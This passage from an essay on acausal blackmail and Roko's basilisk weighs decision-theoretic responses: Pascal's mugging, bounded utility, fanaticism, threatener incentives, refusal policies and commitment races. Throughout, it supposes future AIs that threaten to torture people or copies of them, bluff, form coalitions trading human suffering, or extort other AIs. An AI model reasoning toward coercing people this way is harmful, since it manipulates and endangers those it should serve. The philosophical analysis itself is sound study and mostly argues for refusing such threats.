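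The same biases could affect a list of threateners. Someone frightened of the basilisk may think of more ways to be punished for refusing, while someone looking for reassurance may think of more counter-threateners. Suppose the threats on the target's list give complying a net value of 200 units, but threats it has not thought of could change this by up to 1,000 in either direction. The true value could be anywhere from −800 to 1,200. Discovering another counter-threatener worth 300 units would lower the known total to −100, but the target still would not know whether to comply unless it also learned something about the threats it had not thought of.

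DiGiovanni recommends preferring one option to another only if it has a higher expected value under every reasonable way of filling in the details. His example is research on controlling AI systems, which might lower the chance of a lasting AI takeover by as much as 2 percentage points or raise it by as much as 1. He says he made these numbers up, because his point is that nobody has grounds for more precise ones. He considers ranges the least bad way to represent such vague beliefs, even though their limits can be as arbitrary as a single figure.

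A 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also called *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, agrees with Elga that probabilities should be exact, and so rejects this argument, whose conclusion relies on imprecise ones. But a target with exact probabilities would still need a figure for the threats it had not imagined, and Elga's argument doesn't imply that the figure should be zero.

DiGiovanni recommends suspending judgment only about which action does the most good overall, which leaves other reasons for acting in place. A target might set the threats aside and refuse because complying loses 10 units. This seems sensible for the ice cream threats, but it relies on the further principle that people may ignore a consideration when they can't tell which action it favors. Applied generally, that principle would let a patient decline an operation because of the parking fee when they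 couldn't tell whether the operation was more likely to save or kill them. A target could instead refuse because it thinks helping an extortioner is wrong, which would be a reason even if there were no rival threateners.

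## Tiny probabilities and enormous harms

Even if a target can estimate the weights of rival threats and finds that they almost cancel, any remainder in favour of complying, however small, is decisive if the threatened loss is large enough. For example, if complying means losing 10 units and reduces the probability of punishment by only 1 in 10^20, a threatened loss of more than 10^21 units would justify complying, although nobody could measure so small a difference in probability.

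This reasoning assumes that losses can grow without limit and that the remainder does not shrink as they grow. Most of the debate about these assumptions concerns Pascal's mugging.

### Pascal's mugging

In Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging*, a stranger threatens to kill 3^^^^3 people. The carets stand for the arrows in a notation that the computer scientist Donald Knuth devised for writing huge numbers compactly. 3^^3 means 3^(3^3), which is about 7.6 trillion. 3^^^3 is a tower of 3s about 7.6 trillion levels high, and 3^^^^3 is far larger still.

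A number like this is a problem for the complexity-based prior. If a threat with one more arrow takes ten more bits to describe, it is about a thousand times less probable, but the harm grows by a vastly larger factor. Yudkowsky wrote that he would sooner doubt his grasp of rationality than hand over $5. He worried more about an AI that would do the calculation and act on the answer.

In Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging*, a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal to hand over his wallet in return for ten times its contents the next day. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the mugger would deliver. When the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times, Pascal replies that this is much less likely. The mugger then claims to have magic powers and asks how likely he is to keep any promise, however generous. Pascal says 1 in 10 quadrillion. Because he has given a single probability for every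 promise, he can no longer object that a larger reward is less likely, and he has no answer when the mugger names a large enough one.

Pascal had a stronger argument when he lowered the probability as the offers rose. Yudkowsky returned to the problem in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013). He objects that Bostrom's reward of 10^18 happy days is too small to cause difficulty, because he himself would give the mugger's story a probability below 1 in 10^18. The difficulty begins when the stakes are so large that no ordinary complexity penalty lowers the probability enough to offset them.

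Both muggers deal in finite amounts, unlike the God of Pascal's wager, and they speak to their victims, unlike the threateners in acausal blackmail. But Yudkowsky denies that opposite possibilities would cancel exactly in practice, even before a mugger speaks, unless some mathematical requirement forced them to. Nobody has found such a requirement for the threateners in acausal blackmail.

### Limiting how bad an outcome can be

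A limit on utility can stop a tiny remainder from being decisive. If the target can lose at most a billion units, a remainder of 1 in 10^20 amounts to an expected loss of at most a hundred-billionth of a unit, and the target can refuse. This works only if the limit is low enough relative to the remainder. With the same limit and a remainder of one in a million, complying could still prevent an expected loss of 1,000 units.

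There are independent reasons to accept a limit on utility. The philosopher Vann McGee proved that if an agent has unbounded utilities and thinks infinitely many states of the world are possible, someone can offer it a series of bets that it will accept one by one, even though together they guarantee a loss.

The disadvantage is that harms near the limit hardly differ in importance. Suppose that a thousand years of suffering counts as a loss of 999 million units and that no loss can exceed a billion. A person would then choose a 49.9 per cent chance of suffering for a trillion years over a 50 per cent chance of suffering for a thousand, because the expected loss is at most 499 million units in the first case and 499.5 million in the second.

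Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call this kind of attitude timid. They are especially sceptical of a limit on how bad things can be, since each extra year of a bad life does not seem to matter less than the one before. This makes bounded utility harder to justify as a response to a blackmailer than as a response to a mugger who offers happy days.

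### Ignoring small probabilities

Another response is to treat every probability below some threshold as zero. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) lists the eighteenth-century writers Jean le Rond d'Alembert and the Comte de Buffon among supporters of this approach, along with the philosopher Bradley Monton and, on one interpretation, Nicholas Smith. With a threshold of one in a trillion, the target could ignore a remainder of 1 in 10^20 no matter how large the threatened loss.

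Smith argues that people cannot calculate probabilities with unlimited precision, so any rule for making decisions must allow a margin of error. Since everyone agrees that people may ignore outcomes with zero probability, Smith concludes that they may also ignore outcomes whose probability is within some small distance e of zero. Wilkinson replies that this new rule would need a margin of error too, which would let people ignore probabilities up to 2e. Repeating the argument would raise the limit to 3e, and eventually let people ignore every probability.

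Monton bases his argument on the fact that people live only once. Someone who maximises expected value will probably do well over a very long series of gambles, but nobody lives long enough to expect to win a gamble with a one in a trillion chance of success. Wilkinson finds this somewhat convincing for decisions about one's own life. He finds it less convincing for moral decisions, because so many people make them that even very unlikely gambles will sometimes succeed. A threat to punish the target personally concerns the target's own life, so Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism helps the blackmailer less than it might seem to.

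Wilkinson also warns against trusting intuitions about small probabilities. In one experiment he cites, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic loss. In another, many considered an operation with a 1 per cent chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk.

A threshold meant to protect people from improbable threats can also remove the improbable counter-threats on which the many-gods objection relies. Suppose a threatener has a weight of one in a million, and a thousand counter-threateners, each with a weight of one in a billion, threaten the same loss. If their punishments add up, the two sides balance and the target should refuse. With a threshold of one in 100 million, however, the target would ignore every counter-threatener and obey the original threatener. It could avoid this by treating the counter-threateners as a single group, but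 then its decision would depend on how it grouped them.

### Hanson's penalty on great influence

The economist Robin Hanson suggested that claims to affect very many people should start with very low probabilities. If N people exist, only a handful of them can decide the fate of all N, so someone picked at random has roughly a 1 in N chance of being one of them. When the mugger says that $5 will save N people, the expected number saved is therefore about one, however large N is.

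Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty. In *Pascal's Muggle*, he imagines a mugger who offers to save a googolplex of people (1 followed by 10^100 zeros). The victim refuses to believe him, even after the mugger opens a gap in the sky, because no human could take in enough evidence to overcome odds of a googolplex to one. The victim later rejects a colleague's theory of dark energy, even though it fits all the observations, because it implies that people on Earth could affect a googolplex of descendants.

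The penalty is easier to accept at smaller scales. Yudkowsky estimates that about 100 billion humans might decide the fate of 10^80 future centuries of life, which would have a prior probability of around 10^−68. Overcoming that prior would take about 226 bits of evidence, which he thinks ordinary experience can provide.

He also suggests a partial answer to the problem of the gap in the sky. If seeing the gap is a billion times more likely when the mugger is honest, it raises the probability that the offer is honest from 1 in N to a billion in N. The expected number of lives saved is then a billion, so the victim should pay despite being almost certain that the mugger is lying. Yudkowsky finds this reasoning a little suspicious but knows of no better starting point than a leverage penalty combined with a complexity penalty.

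*What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* likewise treats extreme confidence that the mugger is lying or mistaken as the most promising way to justify refusing. It concedes that some long-shot gambles would still be worth taking under such a prior.

This response suits acausal blackmail in one respect, because a threatener that cannot contact its target cannot demonstrate its power by opening the sky. But the penalty applies most naturally to claims about many people, and a threatener might instead threaten one person with a very long punishment. Yudkowsky mentions a version that, instead of counting people, counts points in a network of causes and effects. A longer punishment would involve more of these points and so be less probable. This version would limit the expected loss from an enormous threat, but it depends on a much less familiar idea than the observation that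 few people can control the fate of many.

### The case for fanaticism

Wilkinson argues that people should accept fanaticism. He defines this as the view that, for any finite value and any probability above zero, that probability of some larger finite value is better than the smaller value for certain. Beckstead and Thomas call nearly the same view recklessness.

Their argument begins with a person on their deathbed who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket with a 0.999 probability of ten years, then that one for a ticket with a 0.999^2 probability of a hundred years, and so on. Each exchange multiplies the reward by ten and reduces its probability by only a thousandth, so each looks like an improvement. After 50,000 exchanges, the person has less than one chance in 10^21 of living for 10^50,000 years, and dies that night.

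The same steps work for harms. A year of suffering for certain seems better than a 99.9 per cent chance of ten years, which seems better than a slightly smaller chance of a hundred years. Someone who continues in this way will conclude that a certain year of suffering is better than a tiny chance of 10^50,000 years. A target that gives something up to avoid an improbable punishment follows the same reasoning.

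Beckstead and Thomas show that there are only three ways to respond to the general problem:

- Accept recklessness and take the tiny chance of an enormous reward.
- Accept timidity and refuse some exchange, however much it would increase the reward and however little it would reduce the probability.
- Deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A must be better than C.

Wilkinson acknowledges that someone might find refusing an exchange more plausible than accepting fanaticism, so he adds other arguments. One is that people who reject fanaticism have to let remote events affect their decisions. If there is a limit to how bad the world can be, for example, the importance of preventing new suffering may depend on how much people suffered in ancient Egypt. This is awkward for someone trying to improve the world as a whole, but it matters less to a target concerned only with its own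 punishment.

Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, examines this kind of argument and a related one about what people would prefer if they learned more. He finds neither persuasive, because the general principles behind them are inconsistent with fanaticism, although narrower versions of those principles can support it. Wilkinson (2023), in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, replies that the premises of the Egyptian argument can still be justified. *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks When Values Are Huge* (2024), a blog post responding to Beckstead and Thomas, instead treats decision theory as a tool that people may sometimes set aside without being irrational. This view allows a target to refuse, but anyone who holds it still has to decide when to set decision theory aside.

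Even if fanaticism is true, it does not favour complying over refusing. If the threatened loss were large enough, a difference in probability of 1 in 10^20 left after the rival threats cancel would be decisive, whichever choice it supported.

### When the total never settles

If there is no limit to the possible losses, there may not be a remainder at all. Suppose there is an endless list of possible threats. The nth threat has a weight of 2^−n and a threatened loss of 2^n units, and the threats alternately favour complying and refusing. The weights are one half, one quarter, one eighth and so on, which add up to 1, so they are consistent as probabilities. But each threat has an expected loss of exactly 1 unit. Before the cost of complying, the net value of complying is therefore

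1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …

The running total is 1, 0, 1, 0 and never settles.

When the list of threats is endless, matching every threatener with a counter-threatener of equal expected loss is not enough to make the threats cancel, because the same threats can give different totals depending on how they are grouped and ordered. A supporter of the many-gods objection might pair each threat with the next one on the list, giving (1 − 1) + (1 − 1) + …, which is zero. Setting the first threat aside and pairing the rest gives 1 + (−1 + 1) + (−1 + 1) + …, which is one. Taking two threats that favour complying for every one that favours refusing makes the total grow without limit.

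Complying and refusing both have infinite expected losses here, even though each individual punishment is finite, so what one gives up by complying cannot break the tie.

Whether the total settles depends on how fast the losses grow compared with how fast the weights shrink. In each row of the table, the nth threat has weight 2^−n and the threats alternate as before.

| Loss threatened by the nth threat | Running total |
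|---|---|
| 1.5^n | Settles at about 0.43 |
| 2^n | 1, 0, 1, 0, … |
| 4^n | 2, −2, 6, −10, … |
| 2^n, but never more than 1,024 | Settles at one third |

In the first and last rows, the total is the same whatever order the target uses. Both totals are far below 10, so the target should refuse.

In 2007 Peter de Blanc proved a more general result about agents that give some probability to every computable hypothesis that fits their evidence, such as those with a complexity-based prior. Under his assumptions, a computable utility function gives every action a well-defined expected utility only if the function is bounded. If it is unbounded, the utilities of some hypotheses grow faster than their probabilities shrink. For these agents, the problem therefore does not depend on carefully chosen numbers like those in the alternating series.

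The series also shows why Yudkowsky wants a complexity penalty in addition to Hanson's leverage penalty. A leverage penalty alone could give every threat an expected loss of about 1 unit, as in the second row. If a complexity penalty also divided the nth threat's weight by 2^n, the series would become 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/8 − …, which converges to 1/3.

### The 0.1 per cent argument

The April 2026 LessWrong post considers many objections to Roko's basilisk, finds none conclusive, and argues that a rational person who already feared it would comply. Its author imagines someone who gives the basilisk a probability of 0.1 per cent, ignores it and is punished. The author writes that, by that person's own values at the time, nothing would matter more than avoiding sufficiently severe torture.

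A probability of 0.1 per cent is not tiny, and even someone who rejected fanaticism might give up 10 units to reduce the chance of losing a billion by 0.1 percentage points. But 0.1 per cent is only the probability that the basilisk exists, and complying might reduce the chance of punishment by far less, or not at all.

The claim that nothing matters more than avoiding extreme suffering is supposed to make such details unimportant. The claim may be right about how bad suffering is, but it doesn't follow that people should make whatever sacrifice it takes to avoid even the smallest chance of it. Someone can think that nothing matters more than staying alive and still cross a road to buy milk. One reader of the post made a similar point, that a harm has to be likely enough as well as extreme enough.

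The author's conclusion holds whatever the probability only if the claim means that avoiding even the smallest chance of extreme suffering matters more than avoiding any ordinary loss. This premise is even stronger than Wilkinson's fanaticism, which allows a sure loss to outweigh a tiny chance of a given harm as long as some larger harm would reverse the result. It also makes the 0.1 per cent figure irrelevant, because a probability of one in a trillion would lead to the same conclusion.

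The same premise applies to counter-threats. Suppose there is a one in a trillion chance that another AI would inflict equally severe suffering on people who obeyed the basilisk. If any chance of such suffering settles what a person should do, then they must both refuse because of this threat and comply because of the original one, which is impossible.

The author could avoid the contradiction by saying that people should minimise the total chance of extreme suffering. A person facing a 0.1 per cent chance of punishment for refusing should then comply if the chance of equal punishment for complying is 0.0999 per cent, and refuse if it is 0.1001 per cent. The argument now depends entirely on which probability is higher, and the severity of the suffering doesn't show which one is.

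Imagining the regret of someone who ignored the basilisk doesn't help us decide whether to obey it either, because someone punished by a counter-threatener for obeying would regret that choice just as much.

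## How rivals change a threatener's reason to threaten

In Pascal's wager, a god who damns unbelievers does so whether or not another god makes the opposite demand. A blackmailer, by contrast, threatens in order to get something, and has no reason to threaten a target who is unlikely to give in. Besides giving the target conflicting reasons, rival threateners may therefore make one another's threats unprofitable, which would lower the weights assumed in the earlier calculations.

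### When a threat pays

A threatener's decision depends on four quantities:

- v is the value to the threatener of the target's compliance
- x is the chance that the target complies under threat
- x₀ is the chance that the target would do the same thing without a threat
- k is the cost to the threatener of punishing a target that refuses

The threat raises the chance of compliance by x − x₀, so the threatener expects to gain (x − x₀)v. It has to punish only if the target refuses, so it expects to spend (1 − x)k. Threatening pays only if

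(x − x₀)v > (1 − x)k

Suppose that v is 100, k is 5 and the target would never comply without a threat. If the threat gives a 10 per cent chance of compliance, the threatener expects to gain 10 and lose 4.5, so the threat is worth making. When x₀ is zero, the break-even chance of compliance is k/(v + k), or about 4.76 per cent here.

The formula assumes that making a threat takes no resources and that the threatener always punishes refusal but gets no satisfaction from doing so. It also assumes that the threatener can predict x, and it leaves out any effect on the threatener's reputation.

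People already have commercial and scientific reasons to build advanced AI, so x₀ may be well above zero in Roko's scenario. If 8 per cent of people would help a future AI anyway and a threat raised this to 10 per cent, the AI would gain only 2 units but still expect to spend 4.5.

Retaliation raises k, the threatener's cost of carrying out the threat. In an example from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on how threats work, Alice demands $1,000 from Bob. She has a button that would destroy $10,000 of his money and cost her $500. Under the formula, making the threat pays if Bob is more than one-third likely to give in. In a second version, Bob also has a button, which would destroy $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own. If he is certain to press it after she presses hers, carrying out her threat costs her $2,500 in total, and making the threat pays only if he is more than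 71 per cent likely to give in.

The target of acausal blackmail usually has no such button. In November 2022, the commenter who imagined the mad gods suggested fighting back by vowing to simulate the gods in their infancy. The person who started the discussion replied that they could not carry out such a threat.

### Dividing the target's compliance

Suppose ten rivals make incompatible demands and the target is still only 10 per cent likely to give in to anyone. If the target is equally likely to give in to each of them, x falls to 1 per cent. Each rival then expects to gain 1 and spend 4.95, so none of the threats is worth making.

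| Number of threateners | Chance of compliance for each | Expected gain | Expected cost of punishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 5% | 5 | 4.75 |
| 3 | 3.3% | 3.3 | 4.83 |
| 10 | 1% | 1 | 4.95 |

A third threatener makes the threats unprofitable, but some threats would remain. If eight of ten threateners gave up, the other two would each have a 5 per cent chance of compliance and make a small profit.

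The result also depends on the AI losing a fair amount by punishing. An AI that controlled a galaxy might lose almost nothing by punishing one person. If k were 0.05 instead of 5, as many as 200 rivals could share the same 10 per cent chance of compliance and all make a net gain. The April 2026 LessWrong post suggests that an AI could lose less by punishing people in only a small, random fraction of the universes in which it exists. But this would reduce the expected punishment by the same proportion, so the target would have less to fear unless the AI made each punishment more severe.

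Rivals might also share the target's compliance unequally. *Factors of extortion scenarios* describes a "threat auction", in which several extortionists outbid one another with larger threats. If the target always obeys the most frightening threatener when it gives in, that threatener gets the whole 10 per cent. It could then spend up to 11.1 units on punishment before the threat stopped being worthwhile, more than twice the original 5. Competition could therefore lead to fewer threats but worse punishments.

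The essay tentatively concludes that threat auctions would not work well, because when there are many threats, the target loses much more by giving in and a general policy of refusal becomes more attractive. The first reason applies to a target that tries to satisfy every threatener. If the demands are incompatible, the target can meet only one, and it loses no more than it would by giving in to a single threatener. The second reason is stronger, since a target known to give in would attract more threateners.

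The mad-gods commenter doubted that a blackmailer would bother with anyone who knew about its rivals. According to the commenter, a god that wants to influence another universe has to find beings who have imagined it in enough detail to know its values. These beings must also have realised that the god might copy them and torture the copies, and that they cannot tell whether they are copies. If the god copies a being that then stops concentrating on it, the god has to decide whether to let the copy go or punish it for heresy.

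The formula suggests that a threatener should not copy anyone if rivals reduce x enough. The commenter weakened this argument somewhat by accepting, for the sake of discussion, that every possible world is real, because some copy of each god would then make every possible decision. The person who started the discussion replied that what matters is the proportion of futures in which something bad happens. Competition could lower that proportion without reducing it to zero.

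The commenter's point about people who do not know what the blackmailer wants is a stronger objection. A threat does not make such people more likely to meet the demand, so x equals x₀ and the threatener gains nothing, however few resources the punishment takes.

A counter-threatener spends less on punishment than a threatener if most people would refuse to help the threatener anyway. Suppose that A and B each spend 5 units to punish one person, and that A's threat persuades 1 person in 100 to help it. If each helper is worth 100 units to A, then A gains an average of 1 unit per person threatened but spends an average of 4.95 punishing those who refuse. Suppose also that B would gain 100 units from each person it stopped from helping A, and that its counter-threat dissuades half of those who would otherwise have helped. B gains an average of 0.5 units per person threatened and spends only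 0.025, because it has to punish only 1 person in 200. This is some reason to expect more counter-threats than threats when few people comply. But if nobody would help A, B would have no reason to threaten anyone.

### Refusing as a policy

If a target is certain to refuse, x is zero. A threatener that predicts this has nothing to gain by threatening and would lose k by punishing, so it does best to leave the target alone. A target could therefore adopt a policy of refusing all acausal threats without comparing their weights.

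*The Blackmail Equation*, a LessWrong post, uses a model of Yudkowsky's to describe when blackmail works against a rational target. In the model, a baron threatens to reveal his affair with a countess unless she pays him. Each cell gives the baron's payoff first and the countess's second.

| | Countess pays | Countess refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Baron reveals the affair | −90, −110 | −100, −100 |
| Baron keeps quiet | 10, −10 | 0, 0 |

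The Baron can choose a plan that depends on what the Countess does, such as keeping quiet if she pays and revealing the affair if she refuses. If she treats this plan as fixed, she pays, because losing 10 is better than losing 100. The Baron gains 10 and never has to carry out the threat, so it does not matter how much carrying it out would hurt him. But if he knows she will refuse whatever he plans, his best plan is to keep quiet, and neither of them loses anything.

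Updateless reasoning supports the second outcome because it judges the Countess's policy partly by how that policy affects whether the Baron threatens her. An evidential reasoner who could choose a policy before any threat arrived would also refuse, as in XOR blackmail. A causal decision theorist takes the chance of a threat as given and considers only whether paying is better than being punished.

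Philosophers disagree about whether refusing is rational or merely useful. In a critical discussion of a theory closely related to the updateless view, Wolfgang Schwarz gives blackmail as a standard example of a case where a person would be better off being irrational. In his version, Stormy is considering blackmailing Donald over an indiscretion. If Donald refused and exposed her, both would be hurt, but she would have no reason to blackmail him if she expected him to do that.

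Derek Parfit made a similar argument in 1984. In his example, two people on a desert island can read each other's intentions. One has a bomb and makes the other his slave by threatening to blow them both up. The slave escapes by becoming someone who always ignores threats, because the bomber sees the change and stops threatening him. Later the bomber briefly forgets this and threatens to explode the bomb unless he gets a coconut. The former slave refuses, and both die. Parfit thinks it was rational to become a person who ignores threats but irrational to ignore the threat over the coconut.

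A defender of updateless reasoning would reply that the policy was worth having despite the small risk of such an accident, and that a person who abandons it under pressure never really had it. Parfit's objection is weaker in most cases of acausal blackmail, because the target never learns that the threat was a mistake. It still applies to someone who becomes convinced that a particular threatener will punish refusal whatever happens.

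*Factors of extortion scenarios* finds no obvious solution even when both sides can predict each other perfectly. The threatener might foresee the target's refusal and give up, or the target might foresee the threatener's commitment and give in. The essay also mentions an argument that the worse predictor has the advantage, because the better predictor can see the other side's commitments and has to respond to them. That would favour a human over a superintelligence, if the human could commit firmly.

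### Why a threatener would rather bluff

In a 2014 statement quoted in *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, Yudkowsky accepts that some decision theories might give an AI a reason to carry out a threat after the fact. But he sees another difficulty, because an AI would much prefer people to believe its threat without having to use any resources to punish them.

In the example with a single threatener, a sincere threat has an expected profit of 5.5 after the cost of punishing refusers. A bluff would have an expected profit of 10 if people were just as likely to comply with it. With ten rivals, a sincere threat loses 3.95 and a bluff gains 1. A target that understands this should doubt every threat unless it can tell which ones are sincere.

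Yudkowsky compares the threatener to a player in the prisoner's dilemma who hopes the other player will cooperate while secretly planning to betray them. Two AIs that knew a lot about each other might be able to rule out betrayal. He thinks nobody on Earth knows enough to be blackmailed this way, even if they tried to be, and he sees no reason why anyone would try.

The same argument applies to counter-threateners, which would also rather be believed than have to punish anyone. Suppose 999 in every 1,000 threats on each side are bluffs. A threat that seemed to carry an expected loss of 1,000 units then carries an expected loss of 1, so a target that would lose 10 by complying should refuse even if no counter-threat exists. Yudkowsky's argument therefore does not depend on rival threats cancelling out, although a large enough punishment could still outweigh the chance of a bluff.

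The April 2026 post discusses how an AI might bluff by following the target's reasoning in a sealed-off part of its mind, concluding that it should punish refusal, and then ignoring that conclusion. The author accepts that this might work for an AI that follows evidential decision theory. On theories closer to the updateless view, the author argues, the same reasoning determines both what the human expects and what the AI does, so the AI could ignore the conclusion only if the human had been wrong to draw it. That is true, but the human might well have been wrong, and the argument gives a person no way to check.

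Yudkowsky also said there were other obstacles, which he would not describe in case someone found a way around them. Other people can give little weight to arguments they have not seen. His published argument relies on human ignorance, so it offers less protection to minds that understand one another better. One commenter on *Worrying less about acausal extortion* agreed that extortion between AIs and humans probably does not work, but worried about what would happen once advanced AIs could extort one another.

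### Wavering targets and committed threateners

People often fail to keep their resolutions. Someone might decide to refuse all acausal threats, become frightened a month later, and give in. A threatener that could predict this would respond to what the person was going to do, whatever they had resolved.

The policy does not have to be perfect, however. If a person who means to refuse has a 4 per cent chance of giving in, a lone threatener in the original example expects to gain 4 and lose 4.8 by punishing, so the threat is not worth making. A 10 per cent chance would make it profitable. When the threatener loses less by punishing, people have to refuse more reliably. With k at 0.05, even a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving in would make the threat profitable.

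A threatener's reason to threaten also depends on whether it decides separately about each person. One that can predict individuals has no reason to threaten a firm refuser, but one that applies the same rule to everybody considers only the overall proportion who comply. If 100 people in 1,000 would give in, the threat is worth making, and the other 900 face punishment however firm they are. The April 2026 post cites the number of people whom the basilisk still disturbs and argues that some of them seem likely to act on it, so nobody can escape simply by claiming to be different.

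But people who are frightened by a threat do not necessarily comply with it. In *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, Raemon reports that about once a month a new user writes to LessWrong about such fears. Raemon also knows roughly 100 people who take acausal trade seriously, are not worried about extortion and mostly get on with their lives. These are one person's informal observations, but they suggest that understanding the idea does not usually lead people to comply.

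Countries have similar trouble keeping to a policy of refusal. According to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, the major Western powers all signed a G8 commitment not to pay ransoms to terrorists, but only the United States and Britain keep to it.

A firm refuser could still face a threatener that punishes refusal even when it gains nothing by threatening. It might enjoy punishing people, or it might have committed itself before considering how they would respond. Suppose the threateners behind a demand have a combined weight of one in a million, the threatened loss is a billion units and complying means losing 10. If none of them would punish a firm refuser, refusing loses nothing. If threateners with 1 per cent of that weight would punish anyway, refusing has an expected loss of 10 units, the same as complying. Above 1 per cent, the target does better to comply unless there are counter-threats.

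Refusal is therefore the best policy here only if more than 99 per cent of the weight belongs to threateners that respond to refusal. This is as demanding as the earlier requirement that a counter-threat have 99 per cent of the threat's weight, and just as hard to verify.

A target could make an exception for threateners that would punish anyway, but an ordinary threatener would then have a reason to become one. A commenter on *The Blackmail Equation* proposed a narrower exception, under which the target gives in only to irrational blackmailers that nobody deliberately made irrational. This removes the incentive only if the target can find out how a blackmailer became irrational, which a target of acausal blackmail probably cannot do.

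### Commitment races

One commenter on *The Blackmail Equation* argued that whoever commits first, the Baron or the Countess, wins. Another replied that there is no "first", because a program's source code already determines how it will respond in every situation.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, takes a position between these two. He considers agents that choose only by expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about. He calls them bullies, because they will threaten anyone likely to give in, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats. Each wants to commit itself before it learns what the others have done. In the game of chicken, where two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses, the first driver to throw away the steering wheel wins. Agents that reason about one another at a distance may share no clock, so for Kokotajlo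 the order depends on whether an agent commits itself before or after it works out what the other has committed to.

Adopting an updateless policy is like making many commitments at once, so a race to commit first gives agents a reason to adopt one before they have thought carefully. In a game of Chicken, if both drivers throw away their steering wheels, they crash. *The Commitment Races problem* describes two AIs that each resolve to punish bullying but differ slightly on what counts as a fair demand. When they meet years later, each regards the other as a bully, and they end up in all-out war. If the Baron and the Countess both commit themselves in this way, the affair comes out and each loses 100.

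Kokotajlo also thinks that bluffing is impossible in acausal bargaining, because agents can observe each other's reasoning. This contradicts Yudkowsky's argument only if the target can observe the threatener. Two superintelligences might be able to observe each other, but a human who has only imagined a future AI cannot observe it. Commitment races are therefore a bigger problem for extortion between AIs than for Roko's scenario.

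Yudkowsky replied to Kokotajlo that only agents who behave foolishly towards anyone who seems committed would get into such races. He used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and both get nothing if the other refuses. Suppose he and another player have $10 to share and he thinks $5 each is fair. If the other player demands $6, he accepts with a probability slightly below five-sixths. The other player then gets slightly less than $5 on average, and so gains nothing by demanding more than a fair share or by committing early.

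In blackmail, the fair amount is presumably zero, so the same approach means making sure the threatener gains nothing by threatening. In the original example, the target could comply up to 4.76 per cent of the time without making the threat profitable. Refusing every time is simpler and leaves the target better off, unless some threateners are committed to punishing refusal anyway.

Kokotajlo agreed that truly rational agents would probably handle these situations well, but he was not confident that the AIs people build would do so. Other commenters pointed out that an opponent could have its own idea of fairness and commit to punishing anyone who did not share it. This would not be foolish if the opponent had made the commitment early, when it looked profitable. Yudkowsky conceded that he did not know how to derive a general solution. Nobody in the exchange showed that a policy of refusal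 would always prevent punishment, but the target has more reason to adopt one the more often threateners respond to incentives.

### Whether rivals would cooperate

Rival threateners each profit less because they divide the target's compliance, so they could gain by making a joint demand. The April 2026 post argues that they would probably manage to coordinate. Its author points out that theories such as timeless decision theory were partly meant to help agents solve coordination problems, and reasons that if future AIs can compete acausally for human obedience, they should also be able to cooperate acausally and do better.

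Suppose ten rivals agree on a single demand and the target is again 10 per cent likely to comply. If only one of them has to punish refusal, the group's expected loss is 4.5 units. The group then gains on average if compliance is worth more than 45 units to its members in total. It might be worth less, since a demand that suits ten agents with different goals would have to be a compromise. The target would also have to be able to work out the demand. As with the shared wish to exist, a very general demand is the most plausible candidate.

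The group would still have to decide who carries out the punishment. Each member would prefer to share in the gains and let another do the punishing, and the group as a whole would prefer to bluff. Agents that could enforce agreements among themselves might settle who punishes, but that would not make their threat more believable to a human who could not see the agreement.

In the January 2026 discussion, the poster expected AIs that do not care about humans to form a coalition and outbid the few that do, because they would all be willing to trade human suffering for a better chance of existing, even if their goals were very different. The commenter thought these AIs probably differed as much from each other as from the ones that cared about humans, and so had no special reason to be allies. They might share an indifference to humans, as the poster suggested, but to form a coalition they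 would also need to agree on a demand that benefited them all.

Agents that can bargain with one another can also bargain with those who object to the threat. If a lone threatener expects a profit of 5.5 units, an AI that cares about humans could offer it 6 to leave them alone. Both would be better off if preventing the punishment was worth more than 6 to the AI making the offer. But rewarding threateners for stopping would encourage others to start. The commenter raised the same concern about human targets giving in to the agents most inclined to extort, and compared it to the danegeld, the tribute that English kings paid to Viking raiders.

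Agents might therefore do better to agree not to extort anyone. In the Baron's case, a threat that succeeds transfers 10 units from one person to the other, and a threat that fails leaves them 200 units worse off in total. According to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an updateless agent might refrain from extortion even when it could profit, because before it knew its position it was as likely to be a target as a threatener. This requires a close correlation between its decision and other agents' decisions. An agent that had always been sure of its own power might not reason this way.

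### Norms that might protect the weak

Critch made a more general case for such restraint in a 2023 post on what he calls acausal normalcy. He expects distant agents to look for widely acceptable values rather than deals with one partner. He argues that simulating a partner is an inefficient way to reach an agreement, because the simulated partner would have to simulate the first agent in turn, and so on. Agents could instead write arguments or proofs about what others would accept. He expects this to produce a kind of society, whose members could also discourage certain trades by refusing to take part in them.

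Critch suggests that this society would probably favour respect for boundaries, meaning that an agent should get consent before crossing the line between itself and another, such as a person's skin, a garden fence or a country's border. Threatening to torture someone, or copies of someone, would plainly violate this norm. If other agents penalised the punisher 10 units for each violation, k would rise from 5 to 15 in the original example. A lone threatener would then expect to gain 10 units and lose 13.5, so the threat would no longer be worth making.

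Critch does not claim to have proved that distant agents would adopt this norm, and he leaves the full argument for another occasion. He also strongly suspects that AIs would not automatically discover and obey such norms. His post gives a reason to expect some opposition to extortion, but not enough information to estimate how much that opposition would harm an extortionist.

The April 2026 post objects that the norms might protect only the agents capable of negotiating them. Humans do not bargain with the animals they eat, although they recognise that some of those animals can suffer. A superintelligence might treat humans the same way while respecting the boundaries of other superintelligences. Raemon's description of acausal society offers limited comfort, since it compares humanity to a child in a room full of adults, only some of whom are friendly.

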